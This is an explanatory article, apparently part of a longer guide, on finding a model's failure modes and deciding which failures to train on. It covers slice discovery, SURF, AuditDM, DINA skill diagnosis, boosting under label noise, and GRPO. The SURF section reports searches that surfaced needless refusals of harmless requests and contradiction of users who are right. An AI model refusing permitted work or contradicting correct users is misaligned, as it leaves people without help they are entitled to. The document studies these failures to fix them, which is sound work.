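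They had planted those weaknesses, but the method also found an unplanted one in a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Among patients without fluid, 38% of the X-rays were taken from front to back, a position often used for patients too ill to stand. These X-rays made up 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images the method flagged. The model may have been treating the position as a sign of illness.

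The method finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a second failure mode. The right caption also has to be on the list of candidates. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, restrict the list further by asking ChatGPT for backgrounds in which an object rarely appears. CLIP then assigns one of these backgrounds to each misclassified picture. Even a picture misclassified because it was blurred or mislabelled gets a background, so the procedure can find only the type of cause its users chose in advance.

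Text needs a different method, because a question's embedding mostly reflects its subject. Huang and colleagues have a language model describe what went wrong in each answer, then embed the question and the description together. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups and sets isolated errors aside. From each group, the system picks a few typical failures and a few at the edge, and pairs each edge case with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. A language model uses these contrasts to describe what the failures share and what separates them from the questions answered correctly.

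*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to sort failures. It is instructed to create categories based on the skill the tested model failed to show, without overlap and up to a maximum number. This gives a tidy list, but a wrong answer may involve two missing skills.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test items by which models pass and fail them, rather than by their descriptions. The single-question tests covered 2,664 tasks and 18 models. Predictions of failures across models reached an AUC of 0.88, meaning a randomly chosen failure ranked above a randomly chosen success 88% of the time. However, two items can have the same pattern of passes and failures just because they are equally difficult, so the groups still need an explanation.

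### Whether people read the groups correctly

A group of errors can suggest a wrong explanation. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs on which an object detector had done badly, and asked them to describe where the detector underperformed. Two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, had chosen some of the sets, and the rest were random selections of errors. The researchers then retrieved up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They called a description correct if the detector's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object.

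Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Three of the students described each set, and for 75% of the sets from the two algorithms, at least one description differed in meaning from the others.

A description's fit to the photographs was almost no guide to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the algorithms' sets. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the way the algorithms select errors explains this. If a detector misses broccoli in a few photographs of pizza and finds it in many others, an algorithm can present the few misses as a convincing group. The study was small and used a simple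 detector, but the same effect can arise whenever a tool shows people mostly failures.

### Searching for a suspected behaviour

SURF, a search tool by Murray and colleagues, starts from a written description of a behaviour that would be wrong in some contexts, such as contradicting a user who is right. It then searches for ordinary prompts that trigger the behaviour. It builds these prompts from attributes, short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query restricts the response format". The researchers used a language model to extract the attributes from Tülu 3's training prompts.

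In each round, SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts. One model writes the prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. Scores above 70 are for clear failures that a user would find unwarranted. SURF stores the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

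$$w(a)=\sum_{j\in B}s_j\,\mathbf 1[a\in A_j]$$

where $B$ is the set of stored prompts, $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$, and $A_j$ is its list of attributes. The last factor is 1 if $a$ is on the list and 0 if not. Dividing by the total of all the weights gives the probability of drawing each attribute in the next round.

Suppose three stored prompts have scores of 90, 80 and 30. If the first two ask yes-or-no questions, that attribute has a weight of 170. If only the third mentions a year, that attribute has a weight of 30, so SURF is almost six times as likely to draw the yes-or-no attribute. A high weight doesn't prove that an attribute causes the failure, because it may only have appeared alongside the one that does.

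An attribute that appears in none of the stored prompts has a weight of zero, so the run cannot draw it again. This helps explain why different runs settle on different kinds of prompt, and why the researchers usually ran 15 in parallel. A run typically lasts 20 rounds, although scores often level off after 5 to 15. Fifteen runs of 20 rounds would produce 108,000 prompts.

The researchers counted how many of 75 final outputs broke the rubric for each combination of model and behaviour. In the search for needless refusals, the share was 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These outputs were the best finds of a long search, so the 100% does not mean that Haiku refused most harmless requests.

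A high score could also be a fluke of one sampled answer or one particular wording. To check, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version, for a total of 90,000 answers per search. Except in the search for needless mathematics, failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. The failures were therefore systematic, at least for those prompts and close variants.

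One example shows how irregular a failure mode can be. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers then collected 20 answers to each of 60 versions of a similar question. Haiku said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The description "Haiku rejects true sums" is therefore too broad, and the researchers found no clear rule that would narrow it.

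The researchers ran these searches without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the failures much rarer but did not eliminate them. The searches also covered only single questions and answers, so they could not detect failures that develop over a longer conversation. The researchers traced several of Tülu 3's failures to accidental patterns in its training data.

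### Using disagreement between models

SURF needs a description of the unwanted behaviour, but AuditDM works without one by training an auditor to produce cases on which the target model disagrees with a group of other models. Liu and colleagues built AuditDM for models that answer questions about images.

The auditor is itself a small vision-language model, Gemma 3 4B. Given a picture, it can write a new question, an instruction for editing the picture, or a caption from which an image generator draws a new version. The target model and the reference group then answer. If their answers differ in meaning, the auditor's reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The training compares each attempt with others in the same batch:

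$$\hat A_k=\frac{s_k-\operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)+\epsilon}$$

Here $s_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts cause disagreement, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful attempts get values of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58, so the auditor becomes more likely to write cases like the two that succeeded. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the auditor learns nothing from that batch.

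Disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong. Liu and colleagues assume that a question is answerable if the reference models agree on an answer, and that the target is rarely right when all of them are wrong. They checked 1,000 disagreements by hand. The target had failed in 81.3% of them. In 11.5% the question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable, and in 7.2% the picture did not contain the answer. Nearly one in five apparent failures would therefore have been a bad training example.

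Of the trained auditor's 20,000 attempts against PaliGemma 2 3B, 91.1% exposed an error, compared with 21.4% for the same system with only written instructions. Two stronger models supplied the reference answers, and people settled the cases where those models differed. The 91.1% may be somewhat too high, since the hand check found that only 81.3% of disagreements were real failures, although the two figures come from different samples.

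A language model then summarised the cause of each failure and categorised it. The 3B model was especially weak at reading clocks and comparing sizes. The related 28B model was generally stronger, but it was worse at counting and recognising colours and more often described things that were not there.

Retraining on the auditor's cases improved the target models. PaliGemma 2 3B rose from 76.0 to 85.3 on AI2D, a test on diagrams, and passed the 28B model's 84.6. On RefCOCO, a test of locating objects exactly, it gained only 1.5 points, from 76.3 to 77.8. Editing a picture can move an object and make its recorded position wrong. The retrained models were trained on about twice as many examples as the originals, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

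A further experiment with Gemma 3 4B partly addresses this. The model's score on SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding, rose from 65.7 to 72.9 after training on the auditor's cases. When Liu and colleagues instead trained it on the same source images with questions from an untrained model, its score rose only to 66.9. Most of the gain therefore came from something AuditDM added beyond the source images. That could be the targeting, but it could also be the new pictures or the answers supplied by other models. The procedure also takes a lot of computing, with 29 hours on 16 high-end processors to train the auditor and 63 more to generate the data.

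AuditDM cannot find errors that the target and reference models share, because these cause no disagreement. Such errors may be common. Chegini and Feizi compared the failures of 40 image classifiers, measuring overlap as the number of pictures that two models both got wrong divided by the number that at least one got wrong. The overlap was above 40% across all the models and typically above 80% within a model family.

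### Inferring which skills are missing

A wrong answer to a problem that needs several skills doesn't show which of them the model lacks. Educational testing has the same problem with students, and *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies one of its solutions to models. The paper's system, KITE, estimates which skills a model lacks and has the model write new questions that need them.

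KITE uses the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". A language model first tags every question with the skills it requires, which produces a table called a Q-matrix. DINA treats each skill as either mastered or not, and assumes that a question needs all of its skills at once. The probability of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right})=(1-s)^{\eta}\,g^{\,1-\eta},\qquad \eta=\prod_k \alpha_k^{q_k}$$

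where $q_k$ is 1 if the question needs skill $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is 1 if the model has mastered it. The product $\eta$ is 1 only if the model has every skill it needs. The number $s$ is the chance of a slip despite having the skills, and $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess without them. KITE sets both to 0.1, so a model with all the required skills answers correctly 90% of the time and any other model 10% of the time.

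Suppose a model correctly answers a question that needs only time calculations, then gets one wrong that needs both time calculations and algebra. If all four combinations of skills were equally likely beforehand, the calculation is:

| Has time skill | Has algebra skill | Chance of first answer (right) | Chance of second answer (wrong) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
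| Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The last column adds up to 1.08. The rows with the time skill account for 0.90 of this, so the probability that the model has it is 0.90/1.08, or 83%. For algebra it is 0.18/1.08, or 17%. A plain count would give the time skill one success and one failure. DINA attributes the failure mostly to algebra, because the first answer is evidence that the model has the time skill. If the model gets the same results on two more questions of these kinds, the estimates become about 98% and 2%.

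In this example, one wrong answer is enough for KITE to classify algebra as a weakness, because its mastery threshold is 0.30. If the tagging was wrong and the second question needed percentages, KITE would write unnecessary algebra questions. The fixed guessing rate is another simplification, since blind guessing on a question with four options succeeds 25% of the time. Luo and colleagues call the mastery scores a heuristic for guiding data generation, not a calibrated measurement.

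The estimates can still show changes that don't appear in an overall score. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary data it had generated itself, its estimated mastery rose for some already strong skills, such as handling money, and fell for weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

KITE turns the weak skills into short descriptions, generates 2,000 candidate questions from them in each round, and selects 500 for training. After five rounds, Llama 3 8B's average over four reasoning benchmarks rose from 43.5 to 45.2. When the researchers left out the skill estimates but kept the other steps, the average ended at 43.2, slightly below its starting point. A competing method that also diagnoses skills but selects questions differently reached 44.6, the same as training on the original human-written data alone. Diagnosis therefore seems to have helped within KITE, but it was not enough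 by itself. The researchers did not estimate the skills again after KITE's training, so it is unclear whether the weak skills were the ones that improved.

### Checking a diagnosis before acting on it

Grading errors can make a model appear to have a failure mode that doesn't exist. In 630 records of attacks on AI agents, Saban found that the share of attacks a model judge counted as successful differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the share that worked when executed. Simple grading rules can also produce errors. Murray and colleagues counted how often Haiku answered "no" to their 60 versions of the sum, but "no" is the right answer to one version, "Is 2+5≠7?" Opus 4.5 had the lowest rates of needless refusal and contradiction, but it also served as a judge, so some of its advantage could come from grading its own answers.

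Small groups can have high error rates by chance, even when every label is right. Suppose the heating company's developers try 200 descriptions, each covering 10 of the test messages, and errors are spread at random at the overall rate of 8%. About eight of the descriptions will have at least three errors, a rate of 30% or more. Each would look like a serious weakness, and the developers could probably think of a reason for it.

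Developers can test a description of a failure by using it to predict failures on new inputs. Someone who hasn't seen the original errors works from the description alone, collecting or writing new inputs that fit it and similar ones that don't. The developers then run the model on both sets. The second set matters because people tend to look for examples that confirm their idea. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve examples that contradict it.

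If the company's description is "messages saying that a fault is over", the developers might collect 40 such messages and 40 that contain "not" but report a current fault. If the classifier gets 14 of the first set wrong and 3 of the second, the description has predicted a real weakness. If the classifier gets only 4 of the first set wrong, the description is too broad, and the developers need to narrow it and test the new version on other messages. Many errors in the second set would mean that the description is too narrow. Five messages would be too few, because three errors in five are compatible with a true error rate from about 15% to 95%. With 24 errors in 40, the range shrinks to about 43% to 75%.

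A description that predicts failures may still name something that only accompanies the cause. *TRUE* (2026) tests suspected causes in reasoning problems by adding the suspected difficulty to problems the model solved and removing it from problems the model failed, recalculating the right answer where necessary. The heating company could do this by rewriting "The boiler is not broken any more" as "The boiler is working again". If the classifier gets only the first version wrong, the cause is the wording, not the subject of finished repairs.

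## Deciding which failures to train on

A real, well-described failure mode can still make poor training data. For example, the recorded answer may be wrong, or the model may be unable to learn the task from the available examples. Developers also rarely have the resources to train on every useful failure.

### Wrong labels

Selecting only the apparent failures can increase the share of mislabelled examples. Suppose again that clerks mislabelled 5 of the heating company's 80 apparent failures, and that all the other labels are right. Those five messages are 0.5% of the 1,000 labelled messages but 6% of the apparent failures. If later repairs reduce the apparent failures to 20, the same five messages will be a quarter of them.

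AdaBoost gives a mislabelled message more weight each time a rule classifies it correctly, because the wrong label makes the correct answer count as an error. If every rule has a weighted error of 0.3, as in the earlier example, each such round multiplies the message's weight by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, after rescaling. A message that starts with 0.1% of the total weight has 17% after ten of these rounds and 46% after twelve. The thirteenth rule can then keep its weighted error at 0.3 only by giving the message the clerk's wrong label.

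The weight grows without limit because it is proportional to $e^{-m}$. Here $m$ is the example's margin, the weighted vote for its recorded label minus the vote against it. BrownBoost, a later boosting algorithm, replaces this with a bell curve:

$$w \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\big(m+2c(1-t)\big)^2}{2(1-t)}\right)$$

The variable $t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and $c$ depends on the training error rate the developer will accept. If that rate is 10%, the examples with the most weight halfway through training have a margin of −0.64. BrownBoost gives an example with a margin of −4 about 1/80,000 as much weight as these, whereas AdaBoost would give it 29 times as much. BrownBoost therefore effectively stops training on examples that the vote keeps getting badly wrong.

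*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) compared AdaBoost and BrownBoost on artificial data that a simple rule could classify perfectly. With 10% of the training labels flipped, AdaBoost's error on the true test labels was 23% and BrownBoost's was 0%. With 30% flipped, the errors were 24% and 9%. The data was designed to mislead algorithms like AdaBoost. On an easier version with 10% of labels flipped, the errors were only 2% and 1%.

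BrownBoost also needs a good estimate of the share of wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were wrong and the researchers set it to accept 18% errors, the resulting classifier was wrong on 34% of the training examples, judged by their true labels. When they set it to accept 22%, the classifier was wrong on none. The algorithm also cannot distinguish a mislabelled message from a correctly labelled but unusual one, such as an oddly worded report of a gas leak. Developers who have the resources should have someone review the examples that a model persistently gets wrong before dropping them.

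### Cases the model cannot learn

Models keep failing on some correctly labelled examples however often they train on them. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found many such examples in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Their paper, *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label next.

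Researchers tested eight algorithms for choosing training examples. In each round, an algorithm chose another 10% of the available examples, and the researchers added their labels and retrained the model. Some algorithms favoured questions on which the model had little confidence. Others favoured examples on which several runs of the model disagreed, or examples unlike those already in the training data. Across five models and four datasets, none reliably beat random choice, and some did worse.

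To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the examples and recorded its confidence in the right answer after each pass through the data. For 25 to 30% of the examples, confidence started low and stayed low. They examined 100 of these from each of two datasets. In one, the questions required reading text in the picture or outside knowledge, such as what a car's emblem stands for. In the other, the questions required several steps of reasoning or had more than one good answer, as with "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

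The algorithms kept choosing questions that the model could not learn, because it remained uncertain about them. When the researchers removed half of the examples, mostly unlearnable ones, active learning reached the same accuracy as random choice with a third to a half as many labels. This diagnosed the problem but was not yet a usable method, since the researchers had to label and train on everything before they knew what to remove.

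Whether a failure is unlearnable depends on the model and its data. Current models can read text in pictures, so a wrong answer about a word on a wall may now be an ordinary failure. But no model can learn the intended answer to an ambiguous question, because the picture and question don't determine it.

### Facts the model does not know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on the right answers to factual questions it gets wrong can damage its answers to other questions. In these experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model could have answered from what it learned in pre-training.

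They first tested which questions Google's PaLM 2-S model could answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and these had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions was lower. A simple formula described the effect well:

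$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,a-8.3\,b$$

Here $a$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has fitted, and $b$ is the share made up of unknown facts it has fitted. If half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, a model that has fitted only the known facts would score about 40.6%. If it then fits the unknown facts too, its score falls to 36.4%.

Accuracy was highest, at 43.6%, when the model was trained only on facts for which its preferred answer was right with some sets of worked examples and wrong with others. Training only on facts it always got right gave 40.5%, and training only on unknown facts gave 37.5%. Training on unknown facts for the full 50 passes reduced accuracy to 25.8%.

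Later work confirms the damage but explains it differently. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When the unknown facts were left out of training, accuracy stayed stable.

The researchers then taught the model invented facts about where places are. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and at most 4 with the codes. The number of new facts therefore matters much less when they don't resemble what the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues suggest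 that similar names share internal representations, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece.

They also reduced the damage by penalising the model when its answers moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Training on new facts is therefore less dangerous than the 2024 results suggested, as long as developers protect the old ones.

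The mix of known and unknown facts in the training data also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies with four types of fact, such as a person's university and year of birth. When all the training facts of one type were unknown to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few unknown facts did serious harm if they were the only examples of their type, but they did much less if the training data also included known facts of that type. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

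A model can get a fact wrong even when it has stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models have stored nearly all the facts in its test but often fail to retrieve them. Letting a model reason before it answers recovers a substantial share of the facts it would otherwise miss. For these failures, developers can try more reasoning before more training.

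### Causes outside the model

Training is also the wrong remedy when the model lacked something it needed to do the task. Suppose the heating company adds a chatbot that tells customers when an engineer will come, and its connection to the calendar breaks. Every answer about appointments is now a failure. If the developers train the chatbot on the right times, it still can't see next week's calendar, and it may learn to state a time without looking one up. They should repair the connection, and perhaps train the chatbot to say when the calendar is unavailable.

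Broken tests need similar treatment. If a scoring program accepts "9:30" and rejects "half past nine", the developers can change the program or state the required format in the question. To check quickly whether something outside the model caused a failure, they can correct the suspected cause and run the same model again. If the failure disappears, the model doesn't need training on it.

### Failures that give reinforcement learning no signal

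Reinforcement learning adds another condition, because the model has to find good answers itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, compares attempts in the same way that AuditDM does when training its auditor. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

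As with the auditor, a group with identical rewards teaches the model nothing. Suppose the model's pass rate on the problem, the share of its answers that are right, is $p$. If the answers are independent, all $G$ are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{no update})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | No update, groups of 8 | No update, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
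| 0.1% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

At a pass rate of 1%, about one in 13 groups of 8 answers is useful, so developers have to generate roughly 100 answers to get one useful group. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the update scales with $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ is the number of right answers and $G$ is the group size. That is 0.33 for one right answer in eight and 0.50 for four, so a group with a single success still produces an update about two thirds as large as an evenly split group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes that groups whose answers are all right or all wrong also produce no update when the model being trained is an agent that uses software tools.

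In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a group of 8 attempts at each problem. Only 45.8% of the groups had mixed results, and the rest gave no update. They point out that current pass rates are a poor guide to which problems will be useful later. If training raises one problem's pass rate from 5% to 20%, more of its groups will have mixed results. Raising another's from 55% to 92% improves accuracy more, but about half of its groups will then give no update.

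To predict these changes, they briefly trained a copy of the model on 512 problems and measured its pass rates on the whole collection before and after. In the main training, they favoured problems that the copy had almost always failed before this trial but sometimes solved after it. The share of useful groups rose to 60.7%, and accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.5%. The trial used 14.7% as many answers as the main run. Even counting those, the method matched the ordinary run's best accuracy with about 17% fewer answers.

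Hard problems can still be the best choice if the model sometimes solves them. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on different tenths of a set of school mathematics problems, with the same number of training steps for each. For Qwen3-4B, training on the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34.2 percentage points, a random tenth by 29.5 and the easiest by 3.5. The hardest problems produced a mix of right and wrong answers in 34% of training steps, compared with 4% for the easiest, which the model soon solved every time. The title overstates the result, since random choice came fairly close on this set and a problem with a pass rate of zero would have taught the model nothing. Pikus and colleagues also report an improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% on a harder competition test, but the test had only 15 questions, so this was one more correct answer.

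When a model never solves a problem, developers can add easier versions that it sometimes solves to its training. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model maps with ten branches of ten points each and asked for the path to a given endpoint. Four reinforcement learning methods, three of them with features meant to help when successes are rare, left its success rate at zero. When the researchers used smaller maps, with five branches of five points each, for half of the training problems, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to solve the large maps too.

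Two other kinds of easy map did not help. When trained on maps with two branches of five points each, the model learned to explore two branches and then give up. When trained on maps with five branches of two points each, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it solved the easy maps but kept failing the hard ones. An easier version of a problem has to require the same skill as the original.

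Supervised fine-tuning avoids the zero-update problem because it can use a correct answer that the model would never have produced. But someone has to supply that answer, and if it contains new facts, training on it carries the risks that Gekhman and colleagues found.

### Dividing a budget among failure modes

Suppose the heating company can pay for 500 new training messages. Its classifier made 30 errors on negation and missed 3 reports of gas leaks. If the company divides the messages in proportion to the number of errors, about 455 will cover negation and 45 will cover gas leaks. If it also counts each missed leak as 50 times as bad as a negation error, about 417 will cover gas leaks and 83 will cover negation.

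Neither division accounts for how much the training would help. Perhaps 50 messages would fix the leak errors, and the other 367 would add nothing. The company can find out by retraining on a small batch for each failure mode and measuring the improvement on validation messages. Separate trials become expensive when there are many failure modes, so *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm that learns from each round of retraining which kinds of failure are worth choosing.

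They used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options based on a description of each and then sees the reward only for what it chose. The model being repaired was RoBERTa-base, a small language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each round has five steps:

1. A larger language model writes new sentence pairs, and the system keeps those that RoBERTa gets wrong.
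2. Three other models check the labels, and the system drops any pair on which they don't all agree with the intended answer.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining failures into failure modes.
4. The bandit chooses some of the failure modes. It takes into account their size, RoBERTa's average loss and uncertainty on them, how new they are, and the rewards for similar ones in the past.
5. The system retrains RoBERTa on a mixture of original data and examples from the chosen failure modes, then calculates the reward.

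The reward is

$$R=\Delta_{\text{gain}}-\beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}}-\beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{gain}}$ is the improvement on difficult validation examples, $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$ is any loss on ordinary ones, and $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is the share of the data budget used. The developers set $\beta_f$ and $\beta_c$. With values of 2 and 0.5, for instance, a gain of 1.5 points, a loss of 0.5 and use of 80% of the budget give a reward of 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.1. The gain was hardly worth having at those prices.

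All the failure modes chosen in a round receive the same reward, so a useless one gets as much credit as a useful one chosen alongside it. The bandit can only distinguish them by trying different combinations over several rounds.

Kazoom and colleagues compared the bandit with simpler ways of choosing, using the same data budget and training procedure. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three tests of the task:

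| Choice of failure modes | SNLI | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 88.48 | 75.04 | 54.67 |
| Random | 89.70 | 76.50 | 66.20 |
| Highest average loss | 91.02 | 78.45 | 69.68 |
| Bandit | 92.60 | 80.95 | 71.99 |

Choosing failure modes at random produced less than a third of the bandit's improvement on SNLI but two thirds of it on MultiNLI, so most of the MultiNLI gain came from training on validated failures, regardless of which ones were chosen. Choosing the failure modes with the highest loss, which needs no learning algorithm, was better than random choice on every test. An impractical method that retrained the model separately on each failure mode to measure its benefit reached 93.40% on SNLI, only 0.8 points above the bandit.

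Having three judges check the labels also improved accuracy on SNLI, which was 91.68% without them. This helped even though the judges rejected many examples. One judge alone accepted 16,147, but all three agreed on only 6,438.

The bandit's figures probably overstate its performance a little, because they are the best among several data mixtures and retrieval methods scored on the same tests. The method also suits small models better than large ones, because it retrains the model each time it evaluates a choice of data. Each pass through the training data took about three minutes on one processor, but few developers could afford to retrain a leading chatbot that often.

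### A decision list

1. **Is the recorded answer right, and does the question have only one?** If not, correct the label or drop the item.
2. **Does the failure disappear with a repaired test, a working tool or more time to reason?** If so, make that change and don't train.
3. **Is a fact missing?** If the model sometimes gives the right answer, train on it. If it never does, let the model look the fact up. If it has to learn the fact, include known facts of the same type and check that it still answers old questions correctly.
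4. **Is a skill missing?** Sample at least eight answers. If some are right, reinforcement learning can use the problem as it is. If none are, add easier problems that need the same skill, or supply worked solutions.
5. **Which failure modes come first?** Set aside part of the budget for dangerous failures, even rare ones. Divide the rest by the improvement in small trials, after subtracting any losses elsewhere. If trials are too expensive, start with the failure modes that have the highest average loss, once someone has checked their labels.

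## Making training data from a failure

Once the heating company has decided to work on negation, it needs messages to train on. A single failure can lead to quite different ones:

| Example | Message | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective example | "The boiler is not broken any more" | No action |
| Variant in a new context | "None of the radiators has leaked since your engineer came on Tuesday" | No action |
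| Boundary example | "The boiler is not working any more" | Fault |

The boundary example differs from the corrective example by one word, but it reports a fault, and the old classifier already sends it to the repair team.

The company needs hundreds of such messages. It could make small changes to the failed message, search its archive for similar ones, or describe the weakness and have a language model write messages from the description. Methods that move further from the original failure can produce more varied examples, but those examples are less certain to test the same weakness and have the right label.

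### Sampling near counterexamples

The 2018 car-detection study by Dreossi and colleagues used training data that stayed close to the failures. Its image generator built each picture from 14 numbers, which set the background, the car models and their positions, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the program placed the cars itself, it could label every picture without human help.

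The team trained squeezeDet, a small neural network for self-driving cars, on 1,500 generated pictures. Its precision and recall were both above 98% on 750 other generated pictures. But the team could still use the same generator to collect 1,500 more pictures on which precision or recall fell below 75%.

The team recorded these counterexamples in an error table, with a row for each picture and columns for features such as car model, background and brightness. In a set of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. The team concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. However, the table lists only failures, and if 2.6% of all generated pictures showed this combination, 13 in 500 would be expected by chance.

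For numerical features, the paper uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. It interprets the results in two incompatible ways. The description of the method treats a large brightness component in that direction as a sign that brightness hardly matters to the failure, but the experiments treat it as a sign that the detector is sensitive to brightness.

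The table sped up the search. When the team restricted the generator to the settings the table suggested, 10,000 attempts produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for random sampling. But a Halton sequence, which spreads attempts evenly over all possible settings, produced 287 without the table.

Training on counterexamples worked better than the usual method of the time, which was to crop, flip and blur existing pictures. Averaged over five sets of unused counterexamples, the usual method raised precision by 4.9 points, and adding 750 randomly sampled counterexamples raised it by 14.4. With the error table, 250 pictures reached a precision of 76.6% on a mixed test, almost matching the 77.0% reached with those 750. The team didn't try adding 750 ordinary new pictures, so some of the gain may come from the fresh scenes.

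### Retrieving similar real data

Few tasks have a simulator, but many developers have a large pool of unused real data. Its labels are often unreliable because they come from captions, file names or users' clicks, so adding the whole pool would also add its wrong labels. Developers can instead compute an embedding of each failure and each item in the pool, and take only the items closest to a failure. The heating company might retrieve 500 messages from an archive of 200,000, few enough for someone to check by hand.

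But a text's embedding mostly reflects its subject, so the messages closest to "The boiler is not broken any more" will probably be about broken boilers, and most of them will report real faults. Training on them could even strengthen the classifier's tendency to label messages containing "broken" as fault reports.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, tested retrieval on mathematics. They began with 915 training problems that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, kept failing. For each problem $q$ in Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems, they calculated the distance to the nearest failure in a category:

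$$d(q)=\min_{f\in F}\operatorname{distance}(e_q,e_f)$$

Here $F$ is the set of failed problems in that category, and $e_q$ and $e_f$ are the embeddings of the two problems. They took the closest problems in each category, 40,000 in all. A model trained with these did better than one trained with 40,000 random problems from Big-Math. The model quickly learned to solve the random problems every time, so they stopped giving a training signal. The retrieved problems may therefore have helped partly because they were harder, whether or not they matched the model's weaknesses.

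### Writing variants with a language model

A language model can write examples that no simulator or archive contains. Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, built an early system in which one model, the teacher, writes training data for another, the student:

1. Train the student on a small seed set of real examples, plus everything the teacher has written so far.
2. Test the student on the seed set.
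3. Give the teacher each seed example that the student got wrong, together with its right answer, and have it write one new example that tests the same idea.
4. Add the new examples to the training data and return to step 1.

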